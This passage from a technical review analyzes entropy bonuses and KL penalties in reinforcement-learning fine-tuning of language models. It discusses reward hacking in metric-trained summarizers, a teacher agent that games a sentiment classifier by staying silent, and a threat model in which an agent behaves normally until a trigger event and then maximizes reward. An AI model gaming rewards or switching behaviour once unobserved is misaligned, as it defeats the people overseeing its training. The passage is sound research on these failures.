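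Where several tokens lead to the same reward, nothing opposes the entropy bonus, so it pushes the model toward choosing evenly among them, including the senseless ones. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a model whose coherent solution steps turned into largely meaningless tokens under a strong bonus, and suggests that uncertainty at one position leads to more uncertainty at the next.

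The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) recommends targeting the entropy bonus at particular tokens, because exploration is useful at only a small share of positions in a reasoning text. It also says that the role of entropy regularization in training language models "remains less clear" than in classical reinforcement learning.

### Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize its reward plus the entropy of its choices over the whole episode. Its return includes the entropies of later choices, so it corresponds to the whole-text bonus, and the per-token bonus is a shortened version of the whole-text bonus. The correspondence is exact in text generation. Each token leads to only one possible next state, the text so far plus that token, so the entropies of the separate choices add up to the entropy of the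 text. The optimum is again proportional to exp(r(x)/β).

Schulman and colleagues define entropy-regularized reinforcement learning with a KL penalty toward a reference policy at every step. A uniform reference policy gives ordinary maximum entropy up to a constant, while using the original model, π0, gives training with a KL penalty toward that model. *Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement* (2024) explicitly uses the original model as the reference, to keep as much of its token distribution as possible.

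The choice of reference changes what an unfinished text is worth. With a uniform reference, counting entropy as a bonus, the value of a beginning is

β·ln(sum of exp(r/β) over all its completions).

With an entropy bonus, a prefix that leads only to a million completions with zero reward has a value of β·ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8β, solely because it has so many completions. With π0 as the reference, the sum over completions becomes an average weighted by their probability under π0, and the same prefix has a value of zero.

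An entropy bonus and a KL penalty toward the uniform policy differ by a constant at each step, which is harmless only when every episode has the same length. The bonus adds between 0 and ln|A| nats to the reward per step, where |A| is the number of possible actions, while the KL penalty never adds anything. Schulman and colleagues tested both in Atari games with Q-learning, a method that learns the value of each action. The version with the entropy bonus seemed a bit better than the standard method, and the version with the KL penalty was worse. They suspected that the gain came from the constant, which rewards longer episodes. In a language model, the constant rewards longer responses, including rambling ones.

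They also compared the one-step bonus with the full return in these games, using a uniform reference, a β of 0.01 and 320 million frames of play. The full return did as well or possibly better, even though they had tuned the settings for the one-step version. Atari games offer at most 18 actions, so this result is weak evidence of how the two would compare when choosing among 50,257 tokens.

Trainers normally include the KL penalty in the reward, so each token's update also accounts for the penalties on later tokens. An entropy bonus is typically a separate term that covers only the next token's distribution. Replacing one with the other therefore changes both the reference distribution and whether updates account for later tokens, and either change could cause a difference in the results.

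### When an entropy bonus could be enough

Some entropy is useful regardless of the reference distribution. Shen (2025) proves in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* that, for a model with one adjustable score per token in each context, the size of the policy gradient is at most twice the policy's entropy. Such a model therefore stops learning once it loses its entropy, whatever text it has settled on. An entropy bonus helps overall only if the added exploration does more good than the pull toward random text does harm.

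Small action sets keep this cost down. Shen also bounds how far a policy trained with an entropy bonus can fall short of the best reward, and the part of the bound that the bonus introduces is

β·(ln of the number of possible responses − ln of the number of optimal responses).

For 24 GPT-2 tokens with a single optimal response, this bound is 260β. If the total reward is at most 1, the bound guarantees nothing unless β is below about 0.004. Because it is an upper limit, it does not prove that larger values of β do harm. It also covers the entropy of whole responses, whereas Shen's training method uses entropy per token. In Shen's synthetic test with 100,000 possible actions, the entropy bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal and gave no gain when fewer than five were.

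Melodies are an easier case than text because Jaques and colleagues' network chose among only 38 actions, which limits its entropy to 3.6 nats per note. This small action set keeps even random output playable, but it contains no information about what melodies are like. The network they trained on the music rules alone, without the prior, drifted until the pretrained network gave its notes an average probability of about 0.026, or one in 38.

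The other favorable case is a reward that already penalizes bad text. By the identity at the start of this section, if the reward includes β·ln π0(x), adding an entropy bonus of weight β for whole texts gives exactly the KL penalty. A rougher penalty might also work if it is large enough. In the four-way example, lowering the reward of every junk string by about 8 would cut the junk to 1% of the output, but loops would then make up about 64%, so the reward would have to recognize loops as well. The necessary penalty also grows with the length of the text. A log-probability can provide this because it adds up over tokens, but a score from 0 to 1 is bounded.

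*BERT as a Teacher* (2020) comes close to this favorable case. It trains a text generator on a reward that compares its output with reference texts, and it estimates the entropy of whole texts from samples already drawn. It describes the entropy bonus as crucial to stop the generator from producing only one high-quality output. It also multiplies the bonus weight β at position t by t^(−3/4), so the weight falls to an eighth of its starting value by the sixteenth token. The entropy of its training data declined at a similar rate, since most of the variety in a finite collection of texts lies in how they begin. The schedule therefore matches a pattern that a pretrained model would already have learned.

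Shen's remedy for the size of the vocabulary also reintroduces information from the pretrained model. He computes the entropy only over the tokens that the current model considers most likely, reasoning that a pretrained model is seldom wrong about the least likely ones. This amounts to a coarse prior that marks each token as plausible or not. It would remove the junk from the four-way example but treat everything that remains as equally plausible, so the loop would again get about 64%. The list of plausible tokens also comes from the model being trained, so it can drift as the model changes.

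A weak bonus in a short run may do little damage even without these safeguards, because the model starts as a copy of π0. With one adjustable score per token, the bonus pushes each score in proportion to

p·(−ln p − H),

where p is the token's probability and H is the entropy at that position. If H is 2 nats, a reasonable alternative word with a probability of 0.05 gets a push about 35,000 times larger than a nonsensical token with a probability of one in ten million. Early in training, then, the bonus mostly revives words that the pretrained model already thought sensible. The push on a nonsensical token grows as its probability grows, though, and nothing in the bonus refers back to π0 to reverse the change.

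## How far a KL penalty guarantees natural text

Unlike an entropy bonus, the KL penalty depends on how probable each text is under the pretrained model. Korbak and colleagues credit this with letting training "maintain the fluency and diversity of the original LM". People often describe the penalty as keeping outputs on the "natural-language manifold", a metaphor from geometry, where a manifold is a smooth surface such as that of a ball. Texts are separate items with no smooth surface connecting them, so the phrase needs another meaning before anyone can test it.

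### A precise version of the claim

Let N be the set of texts that count as natural, and let p be the total probability that π0 gives to texts outside N. The claim is that a model with a small KL(π, π0) rarely writes anything outside N. The bound below holds for any choice of N because it depends on N only through p.

Let q be the probability that π writes a text outside N. Sorting all texts into two groups, inside and outside N, cannot increase the KL divergence. The full divergence equals the divergence between the two-way splits plus the average divergence within the groups, and neither part is negative. So

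KL(π, π0) ≥ q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The right-hand side equals q·ln(1/p) + (1 − q)·ln(1/(1 − p)) minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. The middle term is never negative, and the entropy of a coin is at most ln 2. Dropping the first and replacing the second with its maximum gives

q ≤ (KL + ln 2)/ln(1/p).

Probability theorists call this an entropy inequality. *Notes on Hydrodynamic Limits and Related Topics* (2026) gives a slightly tighter form, with ln(1 + 1/p) in the denominator, but the two forms are almost identical when p is small. The table shows the bound at a KL of 8 nats, a target Ziegler and colleagues used.

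| Probability under π0 | Highest possible probability under π |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | no limit |
| e^−20 (about 2 in a billion) | 43% |
| e^−100 | 8.7% |
| e^−1000 | 0.9% |

These limits are close to the best possible. A model that assigns 43% probability to a set whose prior probability is e^−20, and otherwise keeps the proportions of π0, has a KL divergence of 7.9 nats from π0.

### What the bound protects

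The bound is strong against random junk, but its limit falls slowly as p shrinks because it depends on the logarithm of p. The event in the third row is about 10^35 times less likely under π0 than the one in the second row, but its limit is only five times lower.

The exact optimum of the penalized objective is much safer. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the posterior raises the probability of any set of texts by a factor of at most exp(1/β). At β = 0.125, this factor is about 3,000, and the posterior's KL from π0 is at most 8 nats. A set with prior probability e^−20 then gets at most e^−12, or six in a million, whereas the bound allows 43%. The bound is looser because it covers every model within 8 nats of π0, including models whose divergence comes entirely from favoring one kind of text, which imperfect training could produce.

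The bound also limits collapse. At three nats per token, a 75-token summary has probability e^−225 under π0, so a model within 8 nats of π0 can write that exact summary at most 3.9% of the time. The bound does not prevent collapse onto a short reply that π0 gives one time in 1,000, because a model that always gives that reply has a KL of only 6.9 nats.

The relevant KL is the total for a whole text. A model that averages 0.1 nats per token reaches 100 nats over 1,000 tokens, which is enough to make an event of prior probability e^−100 certain. A low average over prompts can also include a large KL on some of them, since an average of 8 nats could consist of 80 nats on one prompt in ten and zero on the rest.

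Natural text can also be unwanted. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as one way to condition a predictor of its training data. It warns that such a predictor may predict the output of other AI systems, some of them harmful. A KL penalty does not discourage such text if π0 assigns it high probability.

### Probable text and natural text

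The simplest definition of N, every text whose probability under π0 exceeds some threshold, fails because any threshold low enough to admit human writing would also admit repetitive loops. Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue web pages for up to 200 tokens. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, produced text with a perplexity of 1.5, compared with 12.4 for the human continuations. Over 200 tokens, this makes the greedy text about e^422 times as probable as the human text. But 74% of the greedy passages ended in a loop, compared with 0.3% of the human ones.

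Machine translation has a similar problem. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) notes that a translation model's most probable output is often the empty string.

An individual loop can be probable, but loops are rare as a group because there are many more ways to write an ordinary passage. Only 0.22% of the passages that Holtzman and colleagues sampled from GPT-2 without truncation ended in a loop. A model that wrote only such passages, in the same relative proportions as GPT-2, would have a KL of ln(1/0.0022), or 6.1 nats. An 8-nat limit would allow that, so the limit alone would not stop loops if the reward favored them. The rate of repetition in human text suggests that some of these passages may repeat themselves for good reason, so a model that wrote only bad loops would have a somewhat higher KL.

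Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that human text is not the most probable text because people avoid stating the obvious. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) proposes a related idea, that text seems human when its information content, −ln π0(x), is close to the entropy of natural language. Defining N this way fits the manifold metaphor better, because N would be a band that excludes both loops, which carry too little information, and gibberish, which carries too much. In the paper's tests on English, the best decoding methods appeared to choose text from this band. Text in the band is not always natural, though, because a passage that alternates between loops and nonsense could have the right average. The paper treats seeming human as necessary but not sufficient for quality.

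The pretrained model's own samples also fall outside this band. In the GPT-2 test, unrestricted sampling gave a perplexity of 22.7, nearly twice the human figure, even though this sampling has a KL of zero from π0. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested whether larger models fix this. They compared the entropy of a model's next-token predictions during generation with its average loss on human text. The two should match if the model is well calibrated. In models of up to about 70 billion parameters, entropy rose above the loss, and the gap widened as the text got longer.

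Larger models had only slightly less error on Wikipedia passages and stories. The error shrank roughly as model size to the power −0.05, so a model 1,000 times larger would still have about 70% as much. For code, the power was about −0.3, which would leave about 13%. Cao and colleagues suggest that a model occasionally picks a rare token it has hardly seen in training, and the text goes wrong from there. Ordinary language has a long tail of rare words and concepts, so more training data keeps adding new ones.

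The same study found that instruction tuning lowers a model's entropy but raises its loss on human text, and that the largest tuned models now have too little entropy. Some movement away from π0 can therefore make long texts more coherent, but a strict KL penalty would discourage it, because the penalty preserves the pretrained model's faults as well as its strengths.

### Why a good predictor may be a weak limit

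The bound protects only against text that is improbable under π0, so it prevents text that no person would write only to the extent that π0 rules such text out. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that even an ideal predictor rules out too little of this text.

KL divergence depends on its direction. Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, and a predictor of that person gives it a probability of 1%. The KL divergence of the person from the predictor can be as low as 0.01 nats, and pretraining reduces the divergence in this direction. A trained model identical to the predictor incurs no KL penalty, but its KL divergence from the person is infinite because it sometimes takes that action.

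The main argument concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor, which is a weighted mixture of every hypothesis that a computer program could express. Each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's starting weight. Consider two hypotheses about the source of the training data:

- A person wrote it and will continue to behave like a person.
- A person wrote it, but when some event E first occurs, the source will switch to maximizing the reward.

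The two hypotheses make identical predictions until E occurs, so no amount of training data from before E can change their relative weight. The second is longer only by the bits needed to describe E, the reward and the search for a high-scoring policy. If that takes 30 bits, its weight is at least about a billionth of the first's. A trained model that waits for E and then maximizes reward forever therefore has a total KL of at most about 21 nats from the predictor, however long it runs. In the bound, p is about e^−21, so a model within 8 nats of the predictor could follow this policy up to 42% of the time.

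More training data helps very little. It rules out switches triggered by events that have already happened, but there is always some simple event that has not happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of the shortest description of such an event grows more slowly over time than any computable function that increases without limit.

They also tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a pretrained language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the unmodified Mixtral played the student. The reward was the positivity of the student's replies, rated from 0 to 1 by a sentiment classifier. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens. A constant KL penalty was difficult to tune because the agent either ignored it after finding a high-scoring strategy or never improved. They instead built the agent's network so that its total KL from Mixtral could not exceed a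 fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

The agents learned to say nothing, which tended to make the student say nothing too, and the classifier scored an empty reply at a neutral 0.5. Most of the KL came from the first few silent turns. After that, Mixtral also assigned silence a high probability, so continuing it added little. The 20-nat agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fit more rewarded replies into the conversation. The 10-nat agent kept the student silent less reliably. GPT-3.5 Turbo, used as an automatic judge, preferred the original Mixtral to the 20-nat agent in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent in 85%.

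With the same total KL budget, longer conversations had at least as high a share of empty teacher replies as shorter ones, even though their KL per token was lower. This fits the idea that switching to a repeated behavior adds KL only once, and it supports measuring KL over the whole text. It also shows that a KL limit can permit a form of collapse if the repeated behavior is simple.

The experiment is weaker evidence that the agents differed from human behavior more than the KL suggests. Cohen and colleagues reason that fewer than one real conversation in 22,000 (about e^10) would have a teacher repeatedly ignore remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". This is plausible, but they did not measure the frequency, and Mixtral's training text may include scripts and blank templates where empty turns are common. Silence is a simple policy, but not because it maximizes this reward, and they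 acknowledge that the experiment does not test their claim that near-optimal policies are simple.

The proposed remedy is a pessimistic predictor, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any hypothesis that remains plausible. If the true description of the trusted person is among those hypotheses, the predictor never gives an action more probability than the person would, so a KL limit relative to the predictor is at least as strict as one relative to the person. However, the predictor's probabilities may add up to much less than one, in which case the agent sometimes has to stop and ask for help. Nobody has found a practical way to compute this predictor.

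### When the reward has extreme errors

A model can also stay very close to π0 and still get a high reward without becoming more useful. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analyze this case in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the reward as true quality plus an error, and ask how often the error is extreme.

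A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than any decaying exponential in t. For such a reward, given any target average reward and any positive limit on the KL from π0, there is provably a model that exceeds the target and stays under the limit. The construction raises the total probability of all texts that score above t to c/t and keeps relative probabilities the same within that group and within the remaining texts. This raises the average reward by at least about c, because texts with total probability c/t each score more than t.

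Two invented reward distributions show the difference. The first is heavy-tailed, and its reward exceeds t with probability t^−3. In the second, this probability falls exponentially, as e^−t. The table uses c = 10.

| Threshold t | Share of outputs above t | Gain in average reward | KL, heavy tail | KL, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 to 15 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10 to 15 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

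With the exponential tail, this construction needs about 10 nats of KL for a gain of 10, and the minimum for that gain is 7.6 nats. With the heavy tail, the required KL shrinks towards zero. In that case, the average of exp(r/β) under π0 is infinite for every β, so the constant Z is infinite and the posterior from the Bayesian reading does not exist.

In the heavy-tailed case, 99.999% of the model's outputs in the second row are distributed almost exactly as before. The text is just as natural, and its average quality stays near that of π0 unless quality is itself heavy-tailed. This failure is therefore evidence that a small KL doesn't make a flawed reward safe to optimize, but it is consistent with the claim that the penalty preserves fluency.

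Kwa and colleagues also prove that if quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit as β falls. This is because exp((quality + error)/β) is the product of a quality factor and an error factor, so high quality is weighted just as strongly in the posterior as it would be if the reward had no error.

The result depends heavily on whether the error is independent of quality. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The error has a variance of 4 when quality is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores come from mediocre texts with large positive errors. As the score required for selection rises, average quality approaches a finite value. Kwa and colleagues give this value as 0, but the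 calculation gives 1. If the errors were independent of quality, average quality would rise without limit.

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts from a chat model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for texts that the larger model scored too highly. The best one had a probability of about e^−1340 under the chat model. Writing it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL and raise the average reward by less than 0.03, so here the penalty works as intended. A stronger search might find worse cases, since theirs could cover only a tiny part of the possible texts.

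### What each result assumes

The bound makes no assumptions about the reward or the training method, but applying it requires the true KL, which trainers can only estimate from samples. Suppose a model writes a junk string of prior probability e^−1340 once in every 10,000 outputs. This adds 0.13 nats to the true KL, but a sample of 1,000 outputs would miss the string 90% of the time. Applying the bound also requires p, the total probability of unnatural text, which nobody can compute. Sampling can estimate p when it is around one in 1,000, but not when it is e^−20, the level at which the bound starts to offer protection.

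The theorem of Cohen and colleagues assumes an ideal predictor that no computer can run, an agent capable of finding near-optimal policies, and a limit on KL over the agent's whole lifetime. The conclusion that such an agent is dangerous also assumes that near-maximal reward would be bad for people. A model that writes one summary and stops has little room to switch its behavior later. The argument applies more strongly to agents that act over long periods in unfamiliar situations.

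The heavy-tail theorem assumes that rewards have no maximum. Rewards for texts of limited length do have a maximum, so the theorem applies to real models only approximately, when the reward behaves like a heavy-tailed one over the range that training can reach. Capping the reward between 0 and 1 avoids the heavy-tail problem, but it can discard information when very large gains or losses are real, as in stock trading.

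The theorem proves that bad models with a low KL exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed β, training is more likely to increase both reward and KL, which leaves room for quality to improve. They are more worried about training that holds KL at a fixed target, because the model can then raise its reward by making rare errors more extreme while the quality of its other outputs falls.

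## Experiments that trained text generators directly on a metric

From 2015 to about 2021, many experiments in reinforcement learning for text used an automatic metric as the reward and had no KL penalty. The models were small networks that researchers had trained from scratch on human examples of one task, so the pretrained model π0 was a translator or a summarizer, not a general language model. Some of these runs produced broken text, and others produced readable text because something else kept it close to human writing.

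### Raising BLEU and ROUGE

In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues gave two reasons for training on a metric. First, ordinary supervised training, also called maximum-likelihood training, trains a model to predict each word in a human text from the human words before it. At test time the model has to continue its own words, so early mistakes can build up, a problem they called exposure bias. Second, supervised training scores one word at a time, while researchers judge finished texts with metrics such as BLEU.

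The experiments covered headline writing, German-to-English translation and image captioning. The reward was BLEU for translations and captions, and ROUGE-2 for headlines. ROUGE-2 is the share of the reference's two-word sequences that also appear in the output.

Ranzato and colleagues found that REINFORCE never converged from a randomly initialized network. With about 10,000 words to choose from at each step, random output almost never earns a reward. They therefore began with supervised training and phased in REINFORCE from the end of each text. At first REINFORCE trained only the last two or three words, and supervised training handled the rest. REINFORCE then took over earlier words in steps until it trained the whole text. In the final stage, only the weights the model started from and the length of the run kept it near human writing.

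Compared with supervised training, this method raised ROUGE-2 on headlines from 13.0 to 16.2, BLEU on translations from 17.7 to 20.7 and BLEU on captions from 27.8 to 29.2. On headlines, training on ROUGE-2 lowered BLEU from the supervised model's 8.16 to 5.80, while training on BLEU raised it to 9.32. Ranzato and colleagues concluded that researchers should train on the metric they will test with. The fall in BLEU also fits reward over-optimization, since both metrics compare the output with the same human headlines. A likely reason for the fall is that this version of ROUGE-2 ignores extra words, while BLEU penalizes them.

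Ranzato and colleagues did not report human ratings, and a higher BLEU score may not mean that readers see an improvement. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) cites a 2016 study by Wu and colleagues in which reinforcement learning raised BLEU scores but human evaluation showed no improvement.

### Summaries that scored higher and read worse

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a network on 287,113 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, averaging 632 tokens, each with a human summary, averaging 53. They then trained the best supervised model further in two ways, once with reward alone and once with a mixture of reward and likelihood, and asked people to read the results.

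The reward was ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order, though not necessarily side by side, in both the output and the reference. For each article, the program sampled one summary and generated another greedily as a baseline. The update made the sampled summary more likely if it scored higher than the baseline and less likely if it scored lower.

Paulus and colleagues ran a human evaluation on 100 test articles. Five raters scored each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance, without knowing which model had written it.

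| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Reward and likelihood | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on reward alone gave the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but the least readable summaries. The most common fault was a run of short, cut-off sentences near the end. For an article about the racing driver Jenson Button missing a Grand Prix, the reward-only summary opened with two sentences copied almost word for word, then broke down into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." This summary scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.6 for the likelihood-only summary and 44.0 for the mixed one.

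A simplified calculation shows why adding fragments can raise the score. Suppose the score is 2m/(a + b), where m is the number of words that match the reference in order, a is the length of the output and b is the length of the reference. Adding a word raises the expected score whenever its chance of extending the match is more than half the current score. At a score of 0.39, the word needs only a chance of more than about one in five. Common words and names from the article can have that chance without forming a sentence.

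The damage here was text degeneration. Paulus and colleagues did not measure diversity, and they used beam search to produce only one summary per article, so their tests could not have revealed a collapse onto a single summary. They also blocked every model from repeating any three-token sequence within a summary. A model that had learned to loop would therefore have failed in some other way, and this rule may partly explain the fragments.

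When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

### Why the likelihood term is an anchor but not a KL penalty

The mixed run minimized

γ·L_reward + (1 − γ)·L_likelihood,

with γ = 0.9984. L_reward is the loss from the reward training just described, and L_likelihood is −ln π(human summary), the ordinary supervised loss. Paulus and colleagues reasoned that ROUGE can be gamed, and that a model of the probability of human text captures readability better.

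The likelihood term has about 0.0016 times the weight of the reward term (0.0016/0.9984). If ROUGE runs from 0 to 1, the likelihood term has the same effect on the update as a sample identical to the human summary that scored 0.0016 above the baseline. Although this effect is small, it always raises the probability of human text, whereas the reward term raises or lowers the probability of samples depending on noisy comparisons between two summaries.

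Like ordinary pretraining, the likelihood term minimizes a KL divergence, KL(h, π), where h is the distribution of human text. It measures distance from human summaries and averages over human text, whereas the KL penalty measures distance from π0 and averages over the model's own output.

To compare the two directions, suppose that π0 matches the human distribution exactly. The table gives the penalty in nats for two kinds of damage.

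| Change in the model | KL penalty, KL(π, π0) | Likelihood term, KL(h, π) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of output becomes junk that had probability e^−100 | 9.7 | 0.11 |
| Half of the human-like text falls to a total probability of one in a million | 0.69 | 6.2 |

The likelihood term strongly penalizes a loss of variety but barely penalizes junk, because it depends on how much probability human text has lost and not on what replaced it. A KL penalty strongly discourages junk but does little to prevent a loss of variety.

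The optimum also differs. Let λ be the weight of the likelihood term relative to the reward. The distribution that maximizes E[r] + λ·E_h[ln π] has the form

π(x) = λ·h(x)/(μ − r(x)),

where μ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Two texts with the same reward keep the relative odds they have in human writing, as they do under a KL penalty. But if the text with the highest reward is one that no person writes, it takes all the probability that the formula leaves over. Suppose every human-like summary scores 0.4 and some unreadable summary scores 0.5. At λ = 0.0016, human-like summaries get only 1.6% of the probability, and the unreadable one gets 98.4%. With a KL penalty of the same weight and a prior probability of e^−100, the unreadable summary would get about e^−37.5.

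The mixed run produced readable text, so it presumably stopped well short of this optimum. Its ROUGE-L score of 36.90 was below the reward-only run's 39.08, although at such a small λ the two optima would have almost the same reward. This may be because the likelihood term pushes toward human text from the first step, while the reward can only strengthen texts that the model already samples.

Losses that mix likelihood with a reward became common. *Deep Communicating Agents for Abstractive Summarization* (2018) used one after supervised training, citing Paulus and colleagues on the risk that training on reward alone brings "diminished readability and fluency". *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) used the same form of loss for summarization with new rewards. According to Paulus and colleagues, Wu and colleagues had already used a similar mixture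 for translation in 2016. That is probably the study whose BLEU gains did not show up in human evaluation. If so, the likelihood term kept the text acceptable, but the higher BLEU scores did not reflect better translations.

### Two causes that one experiment cannot separate

Paulus and colleagues attributed the unreadable summaries to optimizing a single metric. Korbak and colleagues would attribute them to training without a term that keeps the generator close to a model of human text. The experiment supports both explanations, since the reward-only run used a poor metric and had no such term. If ROUGE-L had heavily penalized fragments, the run might have stayed readable without the likelihood term. Adding the likelihood term fixed readability without any change to the metric.

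Separating the effect of a weak reward from that of a missing anchor would take four runs, using a weak and a strong reward, each with and without an anchor. Paulus and colleagues ran only the two with the weak reward. Their comparison shows that an anchor can limit the damage from a poor metric, but not how much damage a good one would cause. Most experiments of this period have the same limitation, because researchers used overlap metrics as rewards when they had little else that could score text automatically.

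The comparison also provides little evidence about a KL penalty in particular, because it tested a likelihood term. That term needs a human summary for every article, which Paulus and colleagues had. A developer who trains on open-ended requests may have no human answer to most of them, but π0 can assign a probability to any answer.

### Translation with a constant reward

In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) asked whether the reward caused any of the gains from reinforcement learning. They pretrained a German-to-English translation model on a standard dataset, then trained it further with REINFORCE on sentences from the same dataset. The reward was expected BLEU, estimated by completing each partial translation several times and averaging the scores. BLEU on the test set rose from 30.31 to 30.73.

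A repeat of the training gave every output a reward of 1, and BLEU rose to 30.72. This constant reward produced almost all of the original gain, even though it carried no information about translation quality.

They attributed this to what they called the peakiness effect, in which training concentrates probability on the words that were already most likely. After training on BLEU, the average entropy of the next-word distribution had fallen from 3.45 to 2.82. This is one of the few direct measurements of narrowing from the period, but it covers only single words and doesn't show how many different translations the model could still write.

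A constant reward favors no output over another, but it can still narrow a model's outputs because training uses few samples. Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and whichever word is sampled receives a reward of 1. Nine times in ten, the update raises the first word's score by 0.1 units. One time in ten, it lowers that score by 0.9 units. The average change is zero, but if training samples each context only a few times, the score will usually only go up. The same drift can occur among whole texts that receive equal rewards.

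Choshen and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a simulation with one score for each of 30,715 tokens, starting from the predictions of a real translation model. A single update with a constant reward reduced the average entropy from 2.9 to 2.85. In a second simulation, the reward was 2 for the correct token, 1 for the ten tokens most likely at the start, and 0 for the rest. Entropy fell from 3 to about 0.001 within 100,000 steps. Training made the correct token the most likely only if it had started in second place. When it started in third or fourth place, it did not become the most likely within 100,000 steps, and the model became almost deterministic while preferring a wrong token.

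Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, argued that a model has little to gain from further training on data it has already learned. They tested two settings, with three runs of each method. In the first, they pretrained the model and then trained it with rewards on the same collection of translated talks. The best method raised BLEU by about half a point, and a constant reward raised it by 0.01. In the second, they pretrained on a different collection and used BLEU rewards to adapt the model to the talks. The table shows results for the second setting.

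| Further training | Rise in the most likely token's average probability | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | 89% | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward minus its running average | 95% | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training | 104% | 27.08 |
| Constant reward | 115% | 20.35 |
| Supervised, on human translations | 25% | 29.38 |

Minimum risk training samples five translations of each sentence and shifts probability toward the better ones. The constant reward narrowed the model's output distribution more than any other method did but left its BLEU score identical to the pretrained model's, presumably because the program kept the best checkpoint and none was better than the first. The average probability of the correct token fell by 0.12 with the constant reward and rose by 0.10 with the BLEU reward. With a learning rate ten times smaller, the constant reward raised BLEU by 0.09 on average.

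Kiegeland and Kreutzer showed that the reward matters when there is something to learn. They also found that subtracting a running average from the reward improved the results. Choshen and colleagues, however, had found that centering the reward on zero stopped learning. The two groups used different networks and settings, so it is unclear why their results disagree.

The two studies agree on narrowing. Every reward-trained model in the second setting became much more concentrated, whether or not its translations improved. Some of this is expected, since a better translation model should assign higher probability to the words it chooses. But supervised training on human translations reached the highest BLEU score while increasing concentration by only 25%. It had the advantage of using the reference translations, which were never shown to the reward-trained models.

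Neither study used human raters, and BLEU was both the reward and the test metric. Researchers later trained reasoning models on random rewards, which again raised the question of what an uninformative reward can do.

### Melodies with and without the prior

The melody experiment of Jaques and colleagues is one of the few from these years that ran the same training with and without a KL penalty. They pretrained the network on 30,000 songs and based the reward on rules from a composition textbook, such as staying in key, resolving large leaps and repeating short motifs. The rules deliberately covered only part of what makes music good, so the pretrained network had to supply the rest.

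About 63% of the pretrained network's notes belonged to an excessive run of the same note. A penalty of 100 for each such repetition, with a β of 0.5, brought the figure close to zero in all the versions that used the prior. The share of notes in motifs rose from 6% to between 69% and 76%. Here the reward repaired a degenerate model, although rewards are usually described as the cause of degeneration, and the prior limited the side effects.

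The model trained on reward alone, without the prior, lost much of what the songs contained, but it wasn't playing at random. Jaques and colleagues describe it as essentially a random policy because the pretrained network gave its notes an average probability of about one in 38, and there were 38 possible actions. Random notes would match that average only if the network gave every note the same probability. The network predicted held-out notes with 92% accuracy, so random notes would have scored much lower.

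Listeners compared pairs of melodies, giving 192 ratings in total. They liked the pretrained network's melodies less than those from any of the three versions that added rules while keeping the prior. Jaques and colleagues did not include the reward-only model in this study, so there is no evidence from listeners that removing the prior made the music worse.

Of the three versions, G-learning stayed closest to the pretrained network and received the lowest ratings. Jaques and colleagues thought it had kept the network's tendency to repeat notes. The version that added the log-prior to the reward but had no entropy term did as well as the best version with a full KL penalty, although its optimal policy is deterministic. The random sampling that Jaques and colleagues added after training may have hidden the effect of omitting the entropy term, and they reported no measure of how much the melodies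 differed from each other.

In a second experiment, the network wrote chemical formulas as strings of characters, with rewards for valid and drug-like molecules. While designing the reward, the researchers found that the model could exploit it by writing the single character "N" again and again, or a long chain of carbon. They added penalties for very short strings and long carbon chains. Even then, with a β of 2.85, the trained model favored simpler molecules with more carbon, and its average drug-likeness score fell from 0.68 to 0.42. Carbon is very common in the training data, so the prior did little to prevent this.

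### Negotiators whose language drifted

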